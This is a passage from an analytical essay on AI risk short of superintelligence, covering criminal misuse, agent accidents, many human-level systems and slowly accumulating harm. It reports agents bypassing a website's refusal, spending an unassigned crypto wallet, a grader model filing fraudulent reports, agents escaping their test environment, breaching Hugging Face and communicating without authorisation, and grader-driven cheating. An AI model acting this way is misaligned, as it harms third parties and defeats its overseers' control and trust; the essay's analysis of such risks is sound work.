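Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a million lives in return. If you say you don't believe him, he raises the number until it outweighs your disbelief. Most people think it would be foolish to pay, though philosophers disagree about why. A policy that depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a limitless value should be rejected too.

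But the case for concern about superintelligence doesn't depend on infinite values. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk from superintelligence by a tenth, and count only the eight billion or so people alive today. With $p$ at 10 per cent and $q$ at 20 per cent, the programme would save 16 million lives on average. With $p$ at one in a million, it would save 160. That would justify some spending, as on road safety, but nothing like a worldwide ban on training large models. So a sceptic who really thinks the chance is that low has reason to support only modest measures. But the first pair of figures gives a 2 per cent risk, which isn't tiny. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year.

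Some people would rather follow a rule than a calculation, such as the precautionary principle, which usually forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, discusses how it applies to AI. In their reply to her, Cappelen and colleagues take up one difficulty, which is that the danger might build up gradually. If no single new model raises the risk by much, the rule never forbids the next one, and developers could reach a dangerous level through steps that each looked acceptable.

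Attention and money are limited too. The computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar and her co-authors argued in 2023 that focusing on a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from more pressing harms. This argument becomes stronger the smaller someone thinks $p$ is, and it may well be right about how a government should divide its budget. But it can't show that AI needs no special concern, because it only moves the concern from $pq$ to $s$.

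## Harm from AI that falls short of superintelligence

If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, the remaining chance of catastrophe is the term $s$ in the risk formula. Less capable AI can also do a lot of harm that falls short of catastrophe. There are four main routes to such harm, and they need very different levels of ability.

| Route | Ability it needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
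| People misuse AI | Enough to make one harmful task cheaper or easier | Under way in cybercrime |
| AI agents cause accidents | Enough to work unsupervised and get round obstacles | Under way, with limited known damage |
| Very many human-level systems run much of the economy | AGI, in large numbers | Not yet possible |
| Smaller harms accumulate | No more than today's, if enough people use it | Disputed |

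### Misuse by people

AI that is no more skilled than a human criminal could still increase crime by making it cheaper. Suppose that attacking a small company takes £1,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time and has a 1 in 200 chance of bringing in a £50,000 ransom. The expected return is only £250, so the hacker leaves small companies alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for £20 with the same chance of success, small companies become worth attacking.

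Something like this seems to have begun in autumn 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November. The attackers were using widely available hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. It said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and more numerous. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects hostile groups to keep much the same goals and pursue them more efficiently.

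"Marked rise" is not a measurement, and victims may have become more willing to blame AI. Earlier in November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws software companies were finding. But the reported change is what one would expect from the economics.

Misuse could also be catastrophic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might cause human extinction. One is that AI pursues goals of its own, which typically assumes AGI or superintelligence. The other is accident or misuse, especially involving biological or chemical weapons, which may require much less capable AI. The paper cites a demonstration in which a narrow program designed to find medicines proposed thousands of possible chemical weapons. The danger also depends on how much AI helps turn such proposals into weapons.

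Cappelen and colleagues note that if AI makes an already formidable terrorist group only slightly more powerful, people might say that terrorism, not AI, destroyed humanity. However the cause is classified, a government trying to prevent the attack would have to worry about the AI.

### Accidents with agents

The AI agents of 2026 can do damage by accident because they are good at getting round obstacles but unreliable at recognising when they shouldn't. An agent that gave up at the first obstacle could do little accidental damage, as could one with perfect judgment about which obstacles to respect.

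*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. Its written reasoning had included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

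The best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before. In June, an OpenAI agent had also opened restricted files linked to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this took too long, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*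 (ABC News, 2026).

The known damage in Australia was slight. The delay is more worrying, because most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The agents escaped notice without superhuman cunning. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation, which implies that some of this work was unmonitored before.

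*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that covers several companies' models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

Yoshua Bengio has suggested that the problem might persist as agents improve because of how they are trained. Developers often use automated graders to decide which behaviour to reward. If a grader misses a cheat, the model is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to cheat again. A more capable model could find more cheats that graders miss, so its abilities might improve faster than its behaviour.

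### Very many human-level systems

Cappelen and colleagues call their scenario of millions of human-level systems "supernumerosity", a term from a 2024 paper by Bales and others for AI that is dangerous because there is so much of it. They suggest that strategic competition between these systems and people could end in destruction. This scenario requires AGI, but no system has to be smarter than a capable person.

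The number of AI systems matters because software is easy to copy. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a system that matched her hourly output and never stopped would do the work of about four people. A million copies would do the work of about four million, if their owner had enough chips to run them.

Copies of an AI model would also share its faults. Suppose one in a thousand human bank managers would steal given the right opportunity. A bank with 1,000 human managers would probably employ about one thief, and the other managers might catch him. If all 1,000 managers were copies of one model with a hidden flaw, all of them would have it, including those who are supposed to catch the others.

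People would lose control only if the systems acted together and people had given them a great deal of power. AI systems have already acted together in a minor way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents communicating without authorisation and a message board that reappeared after it was wiped. However, sharing messages during a test falls far short of a joint campaign against humanity.

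People could try to take power back from AI systems. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out, and would turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would probably find a way round such measures. Schmidt's point is much stronger for human-level systems, which people would have a fair chance of outwitting. But people might depend on the systems too much to turn them off. If AI ran a country's payments, food deliveries and hospitals, a government that suspected a fault might hesitate to shut everything down for a week while engineers looked for it.

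Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep an essential role even if AI can do every well-defined task, because the work that connects those tasks is hard to specify. Narayanan calls this human bottleneck "a good thing", since people can stay in control without checking every task if the whole process has enough points of oversight. This is plausible, but each check takes time and money, so competing companies will be tempted to remove it.

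Millions of human-level systems working together might also count as what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. If so, anyone who rules out superintelligence in all its forms rules out the most extreme version of this route. But many sceptics argue only that no single machine will far surpass the best people, which leaves that version possible.

### Slow accumulation of damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative one comes from many smaller harms that weaken society over a long period, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor, though together they may change the climate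 irreversibly.

She illustrates this with an imaginary 2035 scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Convincing fake videos make it nearly impossible to tell what is true, criminals break into household devices, and constant surveillance leads people to censor themselves. Each harm makes the others worse. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and societies that no longer trust their institutions can't cope.

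Even AI that never improves could leave a society less able to survive a shock, if its harms outpace repair. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points, and each year AI-related harms remove 5 points and repairs restore 3. After 30 years it has 40 points left, so a shock that removes 50 points, which it could have survived at the start, would now destroy it. If repairs restored 5 points a year, resilience would stay at 100.

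Nobody has measured either rate for a real society. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how the different feedback loops interact, or which early signs would show that a society was close to the threshold. The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest to believe. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, and European society recovered.

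The gradual build-up is easier to believe, because cybersecurity offers a real example. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap". An organisation that put off replacing an old system usually came to no harm, so the weaknesses piled up, and then AI made all of them easier to exploit at about the same time.

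### Newport on harm from the pursuit

Newport thinks superintelligence is many inventions away, if it is possible at all, but he blames the attempt to build it for much of the present danger. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. In his account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took a kind of agent that millions of software developers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies without adequate barriers. He says it did this to score well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

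Newport expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind rather than extinction, and thinks laboratories could avoid it by focusing on useful products and following normal safety procedures. He doubts they will do so voluntarily, so he wants outside intervention. He also allows for other motives, such as OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public.

OpenAI's response to the incidents supports him. The company strengthened its security controls and stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. Neither step needed a scientific breakthrough, so OpenAI could have taken both earlier. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company said in September that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

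The criminals who attacked organisations that autumn wanted money or information, not superintelligence, and cheap open models were good enough for that. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face breach. Even if every laboratory gave up on superintelligence, people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

One of Newport's readers objects that models from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 also escaped their test environments, so the problem can't be limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta is a weaker example than it seems, because it also says it is building superintelligence. A better objection is that ordinary customers also want agents that keep working when something goes wrong, so a company with no interest in superintelligence would still try to sell them and have to teach them when to stop.

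The pursuit of superintelligence therefore probably explains much of the carelessness in laboratories, and it may explain why these abilities arrived so early, but it explains much less of what people outside the laboratories do with them. Stricter rules for laboratories could prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but they would do little to stop a criminal who already has a capable model on his own computer.

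### The distraction argument

Sridhar and her co-authors are not alone in worrying that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harm. Versions of this argument also appear in a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and in remarks by Timnit Gebru, who objects that some of the people warning about AI are also investing heavily in it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

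1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms, mainly because they doubt that such talk has the effects the argument attributes to it. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, though they usually played down the dangers of their products. Nor have politicians ignored present harms. California's governor, Gavin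 Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as fake videos and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

They also question the second premise, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased, and that AI ethics organisations kept receiving funding.

This evidence counts against the claim that present harms have disappeared from view, but interest in AI ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, for example between removing bias from training data and preparing for more extreme dangers. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. That is a reason to check their argument, though most of their examples are public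 facts.

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion, and suggests that an explosion may be "the wrong frame" for AI safety.

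The four routes partly support his view, since none requires an explosion. If AI stopped improving today, criminals would still have cheap agents and companies would still have to monitor theirs. But an explosion would leave people less time to prepare. A hospital that needs three years to replace its old computers can manage if attackers' tools improve slowly, but may not if those tools improve as much in three months as they used to in three years.

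Narayanan, who is also sceptical of an imminent explosion, still wants regulators to pay attention to self-improvement. He thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI develops better AI without people, could end the human oversight he relies on. He considers such a loop a more practical target for regulation than superintelligence, because regulators could check whether people still make the important decisions without having to judge how intelligent a system is.

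### Security, liability and resilience

Many sceptics accept that AI causes serious harm but expect societies to recover from it, as they do from fraud, industrial accidents and computer viruses. On this view, people need ordinary remedies: better security, laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause, and institutions that can keep working after something fails.

The NCSC's evidence partly supports this. If attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses will stop many attackers, however capable their software is. Horne said AI was also helping defenders find and fix flaws "faster than ever", and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had repaired more than a thousand in a month.

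But a repair protects only the people who install it. Suppose a hospital installs each repair 30 days after it comes out. If attackers need 60 days from the release to learn how to exploit the flaw, the hospital is protected 30 days before they can attack. If AI cuts those 60 days to two, the hospital is exposed for 28 days each time, even though it installs repairs as quickly as before.

In late 2026 two AI models completed the hardest hacking exercise that the British government's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up" and wants organisations to go beyond the usual precautions by installing security updates within hours and connecting fewer systems to the internet. The NCSC's own *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a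 response* (2026) says that AI's progress is changing the risk for all organisations. An exercise is easier than a real attack in some ways, since failing has no legal consequences, but few hospitals or small councils can install every update within hours.

Liability discourages carelessness by making it expensive. Suppose an AI test has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $50 million of damage to outsiders, and a $200,000 safeguard would prevent it. The expected damage is $500,000, so the laboratory saves money by buying the safeguard, but only if it would have to pay for the damage.

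This works only if victims find out what happened. Australia learned about the June breach in September, and only because OpenAI told it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's admission that neither it nor the wider AI community has "a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. A law requiring prompt disclosure would fill much of this gap, but it wouldn't help with damage too large for any company to pay for. A company that would go bankrupt after a $100 billion disaster has no further financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion one.

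A related argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or greed, so reducing those failings would make research on extreme scenarios largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues agree with the important point that better human conduct would prevent many accidents. But they point out that people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Also, if every technological disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce such failings is too general to follow.

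The case for ordinary remedies is strongest for theft, fraud and most accidents with agents, where a victim can restore files from a backup or claim compensation. These remedies also work for harm that accumulates slowly, provided that governments and companies pay for repairs before the damage exceeds what they can repair. The case is weak for an engineered epidemic, because compensation cannot bring back the dead, and for a disaster in which people have already lost control of the systems they would need to recover. People would have to prevent both, and might need to do so even if no machine ever became more intelligent than they are.
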